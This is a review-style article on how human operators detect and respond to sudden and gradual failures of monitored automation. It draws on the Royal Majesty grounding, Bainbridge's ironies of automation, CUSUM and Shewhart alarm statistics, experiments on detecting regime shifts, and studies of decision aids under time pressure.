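# When human operators step in: sudden and gradual failures of monitored automated systems

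## What an operator has to decide when automation goes wrong

A monitored automated system acts by itself while a human operator watches and can take over, override or stop it. Examples include an autopilot that holds a ship on course, a control program that keeps a chemical plant at the right temperature, and a software agent that carries out a task on somebody's computer. The operator's job is to step in if something goes wrong. An intervention is anything the operator does to change what the system is doing, from a small correction to a full shutdown. Psychologists and engineers have studied such interventions since at least the 1960s, especially in aviation and process plants. Whether operators step in soon enough depends largely on how fast the failure develops, how long they have to decide and what they lose by stepping in.

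On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced its later grounding to the antenna cable connection of the ship's GPS receiver, which came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the switch. Wind and sea from the east-northeast gradually pushed the ship off course while the officers plotted hourly fixes from the same receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the displays still put the ship within 200 metres of its intended track on the last evening. At about 22:25 on 10 June it ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where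 the officers thought they were. No one died, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The error grew to 17 miles over some 33 hours, an average of about half a mile an hour. If the receiver had instead suddenly placed the ship 17 miles from its true position, the officer who plotted the next fix would have found it more than an hour's sailing from where he expected, since the ship was making 14.1 knots. He might not have known the cause, but he could hardly have overlooked the error. He would then have had plenty of time to correct it in mid-ocean, but very little beside the shoal.

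### Noticing, judging and acting

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, follows Curry and Gai (1976) in dividing the operator's task into detecting a failure, identifying it and correcting it. On the *Royal Majesty*, the trouble began with detection. The receiver's alarm sounded for one second in a chart room behind the bridge, and the only lasting sign was a few very small letters on the receiver's screen. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) calls this a "silent" failure mode.

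Later the officers did get evidence, but they misjudged it and none of them acted on it. The chief officer saw a radar echo at about the time and place where he expected the buoy that marks the approach to Boston. He took it for the buoy, although glare on the water kept him from confirming this by eye. After dark the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights off the port side. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

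A sudden failure is an error that reaches its full size at once or almost at once. A gradual failure starts small and grows, or does harm that adds up over time. The distinction depends on the error that does the damage. On the *Royal Majesty*, the cable changed the receiver's mode at once, but the position error grew for a day and a half, so for the officers the failure was gradual. It was also silent, as sudden failures can be, meaning that the system did not report it and the officers had to notice it unaided.

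The time budget is the time from the start of a failure to serious harm if nobody acts. The ship's officers had about 33 hours. A driver may have seconds, and *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* sorts failures of automated steering by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. The safety margin is the time left in the budget when the person acts. Intervening can also lead to lost production, a late arrival or an awkward conversation with a superior. These consequences weigh most after a needless stop, an intervention in a system that was working properly.

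### When stopping is worth its cost

An operator who suspects a failure seldom knows. Let p be the probability that the system has failed. It is then better to act now if

p × (harm avoided by not waiting) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless stop).

An operator should stop the system when the loss he can expect to prevent is greater than the loss he can expect to cause. Suppose that stopping a failing system prevents a loss of 100, in any unit, and a needless stop causes a loss of 10. If the probability of failure is 0.2, he should stop the system, because he can expect to prevent a loss of 20 and cause a loss of 8. At 0.05 he should wait, because stopping would prevent an expected loss of 5 and cause one of 9.5. The threshold is 10/(10 + 100), or about 9%, so he should sometimes stop a system that is probably fine. If a needless stop also caused a loss of 100, he should wait until failure was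 more likely than not.

Expected-value reasoning of this kind can also help decide whether a person or an automatic device should respond to failures. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares the two by how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person misses 30% of failures and stops a healthy system 1% of the time, while an automatic cut-out misses 5% and stops a healthy system 10% of the time. With the stakes above, the person has the smaller expected loss if one occasion in a hundred is a real failure (0.4 against 1.0), and the cut-out does if one in ten is (1.4 against 3.1).

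Waiting brings information, so the left side of the comparison counts only the harm avoided *by not waiting*. Suppose that p = 0.2 and the next reading will settle whether the system has failed. If the time budget runs out before that reading arrives, waiting puts the whole 100 at risk, and the operator should act. If the failure would do only 5 units of damage in the meantime, the operator should wait for the reading even though p is still 0.2, because acting now would avoid an expected loss of only 0.2 × 5 = 1 and bring an expected loss of 8.

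A sudden failure usually makes p high but leaves little time. The operator can see that something is wrong, but may use most of that time working out what it is. A gradual failure leaves time, but p stays low for long because the early signs look like ordinary variation. Statistical alarm rules can add up these small deviations, and psychologists similarly model human decisions as accumulating evidence until it reaches a threshold for acting.

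All this assumes that the next reading can reveal the fault. On the *Royal Majesty*, every hourly fix came from the failed receiver, so waiting for the next one used up time without helping to reveal the fault. The ship also had an independent receiver that used Loran-C, a system of land-based radio stations. The NTSB concluded that an autopilot able to compare the two positions could have detected the large discrepancy as the ship neared the shoals.

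### Why watching is harder than doing

The comparison also assumes that the operator is looking at the evidence and knows how to read it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation erodes both abilities. She wrote about process plants, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Manual skill fades without use, so a practised operator who has only monitored for a long time may control the process like an unpractised one, making it swing around the target instead of moving it to a new level smoothly and in few steps. If the readings swing after he takes over, he cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own control.

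The operator also lacks a picture of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who must take over from automation at once has no time for this and must decide on minimal information. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, Bainbridge also wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The process therefore needs automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm breaks. Checking the computer's decisions is also difficult, because engineers installed it to decide faster, and on more factors, than a person can.

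Bainbridge thought sudden breakdowns were relatively easy to identify. Gradual ones worried her more, because automatic control can "camouflage" them. If a tank springs a slow leak, a controller that holds the level constant will gradually open the inlet valve to compensate. The level stays on target until the valve can open no further. The gradual failure then appears sudden to the operator, who has lost most of the time available to respond. Bainbridge therefore argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and should also monitor unusual movements in the variables they control.

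Her advice on shutdown depends on time and cost. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop itself. Manual shutdown is enough if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures between these extremes, operators can gain time with responses they have drilled on a realistic simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

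Researchers now call the condition she described the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites laboratory work by Wickens and Kessel in which participants removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately. One common explanation is a loss of situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on, what it means and what will happen next. This can be only a partial explanation, since *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate link between awareness and task performance.

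Another explanation is complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as checking an automated system less often than some proper standard requires, with the result that performance fails. Both experts and novices show it, and it is more likely with highly reliable systems. The proper standard is hard to determine, because someone who seldom checks a machine that almost never fails may be following the cost comparison sensibly, and the habit looks careless only when a rare failure occurs. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes the result as an "automation conundrum", in which a supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as automation becomes more reliable.

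Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether controlling a system by hand helps people detect its failures. In work that Gawron reviews, people who managed a simulated engine by hand detected 70% of its malfunctions, while people who monitored an automated version detected fewer than 40%. Yet when Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots fly landings in a simulator, the pilots overlooked failures only in the axis that they were steering themselves. Rouse (1981) suggested that manual control helps if it gives the person direct clues to the fault and leaves enough attention to use them, and otherwise only adds work. Gawron finds this plausible because the studies that favoured manual control used a simple tracking task, whereas landing an aircraft is complex.

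### Degree of automation and the return to manual control

An automated system may only gather information, or it may also analyse it, recommend a decision, or carry the decision out. The degree of automation is higher the further along this chain the system goes and the more it does at each stage. A widely cited meta-analysis found that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but also reduces situation awareness and makes people recover less well when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) had already reported that having the machine carry out the actions helped operators most, but also made them recover worse from failures.

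Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends beyond the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for it among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and reported that it was absent. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested it. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, points out that the classic findings come from trained operators in bounded tasks, and considers it an open question whether they apply to ordinary, untrained users of generative AI.

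Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested how well people take over when automation fails. They trained 204 students to work as air traffic controllers in a simulation and to spot conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that would come too close to each other. For half of the students, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. For the other half, it only coloured every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, including near-misses that were harmless, and the student had to decide which pairs were in conflict and resolve them. Each student met 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions. The software handled 24 correctly and missed the same six in both groups. These failures were silent, meaning that the sign showing the automation was active did not change.

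Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the software had missed, a gap of just under half a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ reliably in how many of those conflicts they resolved. The extra automation therefore reduced the students' safety margin, and with less time available, the same delay could have determined whether they resolved a conflict in time.

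 Misses, in other words, were about as common in both groups, and what differed was the delay.

The students with less automation also intervened more often in near-misses that needed no action. A needless intervention triggered only a warning sound, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been as quick if each mistake had carried serious consequences.

Every three minutes the researchers paused the task and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation on a ten-point scale. For each point that workload rose above a student's own average, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the software had missed. For fatigue, the figure was 1.4. A student whose trust had risen by a point was 1.36 times more likely to resolve such a conflict, although an earlier experiment by the same group had linked rising trust to slower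 responses. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust helps when it reflects a better sense of what the automation will and will not do, which would mean that trusting operators are not necessarily complacent.

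## Detecting a jump or a drift in noisy readings

An air traffic controller can see on the screen that two aircraft are on a collision course, but a failing pump or sensor may show up only in readings that fluctuate even when nothing is wrong. An operator can therefore look at every reading and still not know whether something is failing. Statisticians have worked out the fastest that any monitor, human or automatic, can detect a change in such readings for a given rate of false alarms, which makes it possible to measure how far people fall short of that limit.

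### Two alarm rules

Readings in this section are given in standard deviations, the usual measure of random scatter. A reading of 2 is two standard deviations above the healthy system's average. The Shewhart chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s for factory quality control, raises an alarm when a single reading is more than 3 standard deviations from that average. The measured condition in such a rule is called its trigger. For an automatic trading halt, for example, the trigger is a fall in prices. The chart tests each reading separately, so ten readings of 2.9 in a row raise no alarm.

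The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, does have a memory. It keeps a running total S:

S = max(0, previous S + reading − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. A reading adds to the total only by the amount that it exceeds the allowance k. Healthy readings average zero, so k keeps pulling the total down. The floor at zero matters too. Without it, a long quiet spell would build up a large negative total, and a later failure would have to cancel this before the alarm could sound. A second total of the same kind watches for falls.

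This example uses k = 0.5 and h = 5 and leaves out the noise. If the readings jump to 4 and stay there, the Shewhart chart alarms at the first reading of 4. The cumulative sum reaches 3.5 at that reading and 7 at the next, when it alarms. If the readings instead drift upwards by 0.1 each time, the Shewhart chart does not alarm until reading 31, which is 3.1. The cumulative sum stays at zero for the first five readings, then grows by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. It reaches 4.5 at reading 14 and 5.5 at reading 15, when it alarms.

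If serious harm begins when the error reaches 4 standard deviations, the drift takes 40 readings to become harmful. An operator who acts on the alarm at once has a safety margin of 25 readings with the cumulative sum and 9 with the Shewhart chart. The cumulative sum's advantage shrinks as the drift gets faster. At 1 standard deviation per reading, both rules alarm at reading 4, and at 2 per reading, the Shewhart chart alarms one reading earlier. Whether a failure counts as sudden therefore depends partly on how often somebody takes a reading.

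Noise also narrows the gap, because one high reading can cross the Shewhart limit long before the average does. With normally distributed noise and the same drift of 0.1, the Shewhart chart is more likely than not to have raised an alarm by reading 19, well before reading 31. The cumulative sum reaches the same probability by reading 15 at the latest. It is still the better rule for this drift, but its advantage is smaller than it was without noise.

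### False alarms and delay

The usual measure of an alarm rule is its average run length, the average number of readings until it alarms. This is the average time between false alarms when the system is healthy, and the average delay before an alarm when its readings have shifted. The following figures come from a table by JMP, a maker of statistical software, and apply to charts that detect both rises and falls.

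| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart | Cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (healthy system) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

The cumulative sum detects small lasting shifts faster than the Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms. With one reading a minute from a healthy system, the Shewhart chart would give a false alarm about every six hours and the cumulative sum about every eight. After a lasting shift of half a standard deviation, the Shewhart chart would take more than two and a half hours to respond, and the cumulative sum would take 38 minutes.

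These are averages, and single runs vary widely. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* derives the figure of 370 from the chance that a healthy reading falls outside the limits, which is 0.00135 on each side. False alarms occur at random, on average once every 370 readings, so the chance of at least one in the first 100 readings is about 24%.

An engineer can make the cumulative sum detect a shift sooner by lowering h, but this causes more false alarms. If the fault may be present from the start, starting the total above zero also speeds up detection and adds fewer false alarms. SigmaXL calculates that starting at 2.5 catches a shift of 1 standard deviation after 6.35 readings on average instead of 10.38, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430. This suits a system that has just come back from repair, when a fault is more likely than usual.

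Choosing k requires a guess about the failure. *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture by Bourazas (2026), recommends setting k to half the size of the shift one most wants to catch. If that size is δ and the readings are normally distributed, then δ × (reading − δ/2) is the logarithm of how many times more likely the reading is after the shift than before it. The cumulative sum therefore adds up the evidence of failure from each reading. A small k is ideal for small shifts but makes the chart slow to react to large ones. Running a Shewhart chart alongside covers both, but the two together could raise a false alarm as often as once in about 200 readings.

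### The quickest possible detection

No rule can shorten the delay indefinitely without raising more false alarms. The theory of quickest detection is used to find the rule with the shortest delay at a permitted level of false alarms. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev, who published early results in 1963, treated the moment of failure as random, with known odds. His rule updates the probability that the failure has already happened after each reading, and raises the alarm when this probability passes a threshold. This probability is the p in the earlier cost comparison. According to *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016), the rule has the shortest average delay of all rules that keep the probability of a false alarm below a given limit, as that limit approaches zero.

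In 1971, Gary Lorden approached the problem without assuming known odds of failure. He required an average of at least γ readings between false alarms and looked for the rule with the shortest delay in the worst case, when both the moment of failure and the readings before it are least favourable. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, describes his proof that the cumulative sum meets this standard in the limit as false alarms become very rare. According to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), Moustakides showed in 1986 that the cumulative sum is exactly optimal for any γ of at least 1.

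For normally distributed readings and a large γ, the best achievable delay after a shift of δ standard deviations is roughly

delay ≈ ln γ ÷ (δ²/2).

Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed number of readings to the delay: about 74 for a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, 4.6 for a shift of 1 and 0.3 for a shift of 4. Someone who watches only for large, sudden failures can therefore avoid nearly all false alarms with almost no added delay, but the same protection for small changes may use up much of the available time.

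The rarer failures are, the rarer false alarms should be. If a system fails once in 10,000 readings and the rule raises a false alarm every 465 readings, there will be more than 21 false alarms for each real one, and only about 4% of alarms will be real. That is below the earlier threshold of 9% for stopping the system, so an operator who stopped it at every alarm would lose more than he saved. He would break even with false alarms 1,000 readings apart, which by the formula would add only about a reading and a half to the delay in detecting a shift of 1 standard deviation.

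He could also keep the sensitive rule and treat its alarm as a reason to look more closely. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) considers such arrangements, including radar tracking, where a second mechanism filters out the frequent false alarms raised long before a change occurs. Its theorem supports using the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, a relative of Shiryaev's rule, in these circumstances.

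All of these optimality results assume a sudden change, however small. The readings follow one pattern until some moment and a different one from then on. Shiryaev's 1963 result concerns a change in the "drift" of Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement, but drift there means the average rate of movement, which also changes suddenly. When the average of the readings moves gradually away from normal, no single δ describes the failure and the proofs no longer apply. The worked example suggests that the cumulative sum is still a good rule for slow drifts, but Lorden's theorem does not prove that it is the best one. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), the manual of a software package for evaluating control charts, treats run lengths under drift as a separate calculation.

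Detection rules are also usually judged by their average delay. This can be the wrong measure when there is a fixed time limit, because an alarm that comes after the harm is of little use, however early other alarms were. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* makes this point about changes that must be caught within a fixed interval. If an operator needs an alarm within ten readings, the rule with the shortest average delay may not be the one that most often meets that limit.

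### How people compare with the ideal

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested people on a problem whose correct answer can be calculated. A computer drew coloured balls from a "red" urn, in which most balls were red. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to a "blue" urn with the proportions reversed. The switch corresponds to a sudden, silent failure, and the balls correspond to noisy readings.

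The majority colour made up 60%, 75% or 90% of each urn, and the chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The 40 participants could see these figures throughout. After each of the ten balls in a round, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and their pay depended on accuracy.

The correct estimate is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that the switch has happened divided by the probability that it has not. If q is the chance of a switch and d is the ratio of majority to minority balls, then after a blue ball

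new odds = d × (old odds + q) ÷ (1 − q).

After a red ball, one divides by d instead of multiplying. If a round starts with two blue balls, the probability that a switch has happened is only 17% with 60/40 urns and a 5% chance of a switch, but 92% with 90/10 urns and a 10% chance. A person who answered 60% in both systems would overreact in the first and underreact in the second.

Massey and Wu predicted roughly this mistake. Their hypothesis of "system neglect" is that people respond mainly to the signals and too little to how informative a system's signals are and how often the system changes. People should therefore be most likely to overreact when a system is stable and its signals are noisy, and to underreact when it is unstable and its signals are clear. The hypothesis is about how reactions differ between systems and leaves open whether people overreact or underreact overall.

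One of the three experiments resembled an operator's choice between acting and waiting. Fifty students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct answer. They should have started predicting blue as soon as the blue urn became more likely than the red one. Instead, they first predicted blue when the true probability of a switch averaged only 11% in the most stable system with the noisiest signals, and 90% in the least stable system with the clearest signals. An operator who did the same would make many needless stops in the first system and intervene late in the second. Overall, the students changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have.

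When people gave probabilities instead, they tended to underreact. After a blue ball, the typical estimate rose by 8 percentage points when it should have risen by 16. The raw figures support system neglect less clearly than Massey and Wu suggest. In the least stable system with the clearest signals, estimates rose by 12 points instead of 23. In the most stable and noisiest one, they rose by 2 instead of 6. The shortfall was larger in points in the first system but proportionally larger in the second. A statistical model that separately estimated how much weight people gave to the chance of a switch and to the clarity of the signals provides better support. All nine comparisons between its estimates went in the predicted direction.

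Ordinary error could produce a similar pattern, since someone whose correct answer is close to 100% can err much further down than up. Massey and Wu therefore ran an experiment with 32 undergraduates in which the correct final answer was always about 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, the correct estimate was 41% after three red balls followed by three blue ones in a stable system with noisy signals. It was also 41% after a less suggestive sequence in an unstable system with clear signals. Participants still gave higher estimates when the sequence looked more suggestive, as predicted, and 29 of the 32 did so in most comparisons.

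### Later tests and objections

Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand forecasting behavior*, tested how people forecast a quantity whose underlying level could keep shifting. This is somewhat closer to a gradual failure than a single switch is, although the level could move either way. After each period, a forecaster should correct the forecast by some fraction of the latest error. When the level never shifted, the right fraction was zero because every error was noise, but participants corrected by 0.39. When the level shifted a lot, the right fraction was 0.94, and they corrected by 0.70. Overreaction in stable conditions reduced their accuracy more than underreaction in unstable ones.

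Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, repeated these two conditions with 274 students at two universities. Where the correct fraction was zero, the fractions at the two sites were 0.37 and 0.29, and where it was 0.94, the fraction was 0.79 at both. The deviations were slightly smaller than in the original experiment but in the same direction.

Practice helps only a little. In the 2005 experiments the system changed from round to round, which may have kept participants from getting used to any one system. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave each of 240 students 20 rounds with a single system and told them after every round when the switch had occurred. Of 48 comparisons between systems, 43 followed the predicted pattern over the whole experiment, and 40 did in the last four rounds. The students earned $11.05 on average.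 A perfect calculator would have earned $12.95, and someone who always answered 50% would have earned $8.00. Most of the improvement came in systems with clear signals. Li and colleagues relate the improvement to the consistency of the feedback, meaning how well the best responses for one round would have worked in the others.

They also describe the students' behaviour with a simple rule. It adds a fixed amount to the estimate after each blue ball and a different, usually negative, amount after each red one, and keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. The rule resembles a cumulative sum, and with the right amounts it comes close to the correct probabilities. The amount for a blue ball should be about 5 points in the most stable and noisiest system and 58 points in the least stable and clearest. A person who used 25 points in every system would show system neglect. The students adjusted the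 amounts to their system, but not enough. On this account, people accumulate evidence reasonably and mainly lack the calibration that an engineer provides by choosing k and h.

*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern in 30 people whose brains were scanned during the task. According to the paper's model, participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as if it were 3.7%, and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%, so a tenfold difference shrank to less than twofold. The journal's editors objected that the behaviour has other possible explanations. For instance, participants may have drifted towards the average of all the systems they met in the experiment, or reported their beliefs in a biased way.

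The experiment by Li and colleagues makes the first of these alternatives less likely, because each student encountered only one system and still showed the pattern. The students may still have arrived with some idea of a typical system. The cause matters less to an operator's employer than the pattern itself, which has now appeared in several laboratories and with more than one task. But participants in most of these experiments received exact figures for the stability of the system and the quality of its signals. Operators seldom have such figures, and nobody has shown that they would do better without them.

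System neglect affects how operators judge readings, while complacency affects whether they check them. Operators of highly reliable automation work with a stable system, so system neglect should make them overreact if its signals are noisy. Research on complacency finds that they miss failures. Participants in the urn experiments had to look at every ball and give an answer, so they could misjudge the evidence but not overlook it. An operator may fail to look at all, and a pilot's detection time in a simulator includes the time spent looking elsewhere. The same operator could make both mistakes, rarely checking a reliable system and overreacting to a stray reading when they do check.

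### Displays that make slow change visible

A display can help people detect a drift by changing how the evidence looks. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed people 80 years of records from a fictional town. One group saw a graph of average winter temperatures, and the other saw a graph of whether the local lake had frozen completely each winter. The change was gradual in both formats, and the researchers matched each pair of graphs so that the trend was equally strong.

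The 387 people who saw the yes/no ice record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. The 379 who saw temperatures rated it at 6.6. The difference is 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. People who saw only the ice record even thought the *temperature* had changed more than people who saw the temperatures did. With data from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Adding a trend line to the temperature graph did not remove the difference.

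Liu and colleagues suggest that yes/no records create an illusion of a sudden shift. In a further experiment with 392 people, 73% of those who saw the ice record reported a point of marked change, against 56% of those who saw temperatures, although neither set of data contained one. People who reported such a point also rated the impact higher. A statistical model for detecting a single change point made a similar mistake. A slow rise in temperature could pass as ordinary scatter, whereas a growing number of ice-free winters looked like a change in the underlying rate. Emotion may also contribute, since a lake without ice means no skating. When the researchers relabelled the same yes/no data as above or below 29°F, the labels made a difference only where the trend was unclear.

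This evidence is indirect for operators. Participants saw the whole record at one sitting and rated what had already happened, while an operator receives readings one at a time and has to decide whether to intervene. The main experiments also used only records with a real trend, so they cannot show whether a yes/no display would make people see changes in a healthy system too, which would lead operators to stop it needlessly.

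A yes/no record also discards information. If a display splits normally distributed readings at their average, it keeps about 64% of the information about a small shift, so an ideal observer would need over 50% more readings to detect it. The gain from using a yes/no record must therefore come entirely from people noticing more of the information that remains. An operator who mistakes a drift for a jump may also look for the cause in whatever happened at the time of the apparent jump, long after the fault began. Liu and colleagues recommend showing the yes/no record next to the continuous one where possible, which would reduce both problems.

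Another option is to plot the cumulative sum, which stays near zero while the system is healthy and climbs steadily after even a small lasting shift. On the *Royal Majesty*, a yes/no display could have shown every hour whether the GPS and Loran-C positions agreed to within two miles. At the error's average rate of growth, the display would have changed from yes to no after about four hours, some 29 hours before the grounding.

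## Overruling a decision aid under time pressure or at a cost

A five-second deadline or a heavy penalty for being wrong may change how an operator uses the evidence, even when the display is clear. Psychologists study this with decision aids, which recommend an answer but leave the decision to a person. Overruling the aid is a simple form of intervention. Researchers can change the deadline or the penalties while the aid keeps making the same errors, which they could hardly do in a working control room.

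### Searching luggage against the clock

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to look for threats in X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the advice appeared before people inspected the image, and the shorter time made them perform worse with or without an aid. In the second, the advice appeared after their inspection but before their final decision, and the shorter time worsened performance only among those who worked alone.

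Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. A person is less accurate than an aid only if they overrule its correct advice more often than its wrong advice.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) recorded how much of each image 45 novices searched. The novices looked for a gun or a knife by moving a small window over a greyed-out image with the mouse. One group had 5 seconds per image and the other had 10. Everyone searched half of the images alone and half with an aid that was right 85% of the time. In every 60 images, the aid gave eight false alarms and had one miss.

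People with 10 seconds were right on 90.4% of images, and people with 5 seconds on 83.7%. The 10-second group was more accurate than the aid, so they had good reason to overrule it. The 5-second group would have done slightly better by accepting every recommendation. Yet the shorter deadline reduced accuracy about as much with the aid as without it, and the researchers found no sign that hurried people depended on the aid more.

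The extra errors were mostly misses. When a bag held no weapon, people with less time uncovered less of the image before deciding it was safe. The rules may also have contributed, because running out of time counted as answering "no weapon", which was a miss if the bag held one.

Other researchers have found that time pressure does make people follow an aid more. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task. Those under time pressure depended more on the aid, which improved the combined performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes the same work in terms of people overruling the aid. With enough time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done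 alone, while under time pressure they followed it and did at least as well as the aid alone.

Rieger and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies set much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. Their own task was also fairly easy and their aid only moderately reliable. By this explanation, people turn to the aid when the deadline leaves them little other basis for a decision. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people planning simulated missile strikes used the automation more often when time was short, but they detected no significant change in strategy.

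### How evidence builds up to a decision

Evidence accumulation models explain why faster decisions are usually less accurate. In a common version, the drift diffusion model, a person judging whether a system has failed keeps a running total of the evidence, which rises with signs of failure and falls with signs of health. The person answers "failed" when the total reaches an upper threshold and "healthy" when it reaches a lower one. The evidence could be glimpses of a weapon, signs that two aircraft will meet, or steering error that a driver sees build up.

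Three quantities determine the answer and the time it takes. The rate is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct answer, and is higher when the signs are clear and the person is paying attention. The threshold is the amount of evidence the person requires before answering. A starting bias puts the total closer to one answer before any evidence arrives. The models also include the time taken to see the display and press the key.

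The table gives a worked example. In the first row, the total moves towards the correct answer by 1 unit a second on average, with a random scatter of 1 unit over each second. The thresholds are 1 unit above and below zero.

| Change to the example | Failures recognised | Healthy systems stopped | Average time to decide after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 12% | 0.76 s |
| Thresholds twice as far away | 98% | 2% | 1.93 s |
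| Rate halved | 73% | 27% | 0.92 s |
| Start halfway to "failed" | 97% | 36% | 0.44 s |

Someone who expects a deadline can decide faster by lowering the thresholds, which means moving from the second row to the first. A starting bias saves even more time after a failure but causes many needless stops. Halving the rate makes decisions both slower and less accurate, so an operator who both hesitates and makes errors may have a poor display or be overloaded, and more cautious instructions would not fix either problem.

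Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, review what researchers have learned by fitting such models to realistic tasks. An air traffic controller who feels short of time may lower both thresholds and favour the answer that two aircraft are in conflict. This causes more false alarms but protects against misses. The hurried luggage screeners shifted the other way, towards "no weapon". One difference is that giving no response counted as "no weapon" in their task, whereas a controller who misses a conflict risks a collision. A deadline may therefore make people more likely to intervene in one system and less likely to intervene in another.

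Deadlines can also affect the rate at which evidence builds up. In a simulated maritime surveillance task that Boag and colleagues describe, people with less time to classify ships put more effort into each one, so the rate rose. But the evidence distinguished less well between right and wrong answers, and accuracy fell. At the extreme, people may hardly use the evidence at all. *Participants' speed-accuracy trade-off behavior in high-stress situations in simulator studies* reports that some people responding to a takeover request in a driving simulator, or searching a virtual industrial site, ignored obvious visual cues and failed tasks they could have completed.

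Most of this evidence comes from short decisions. According to Boag and colleagues, the models fit well when responses take between 2 and 10 seconds on average, but over longer periods people may go through several separate stages of thought. The same equations may therefore not describe an officer who plots fixes for a day and a half.

### Where the aid's advice enters

Rieger, Koob and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems*, found that an alarm system's advice affected decisions in two ways. People needed less evidence to agree with the system than to disagree with it, and evidence built up faster when its recommendation was correct.

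In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues found a different mechanism. Each of their 24 participants made 2,400 decisions about whether two simulated aircraft would pass too close to each other, with up to 8 seconds for each. In half the trials, they had an aid that was right 90% of the time. Participants were right on 89% of comparable trials without advice, 94% when the advice was correct and 73% when it was wrong. Overall, they were right about 92% of the time with the aid, slightly more often than either they or the aid alone.

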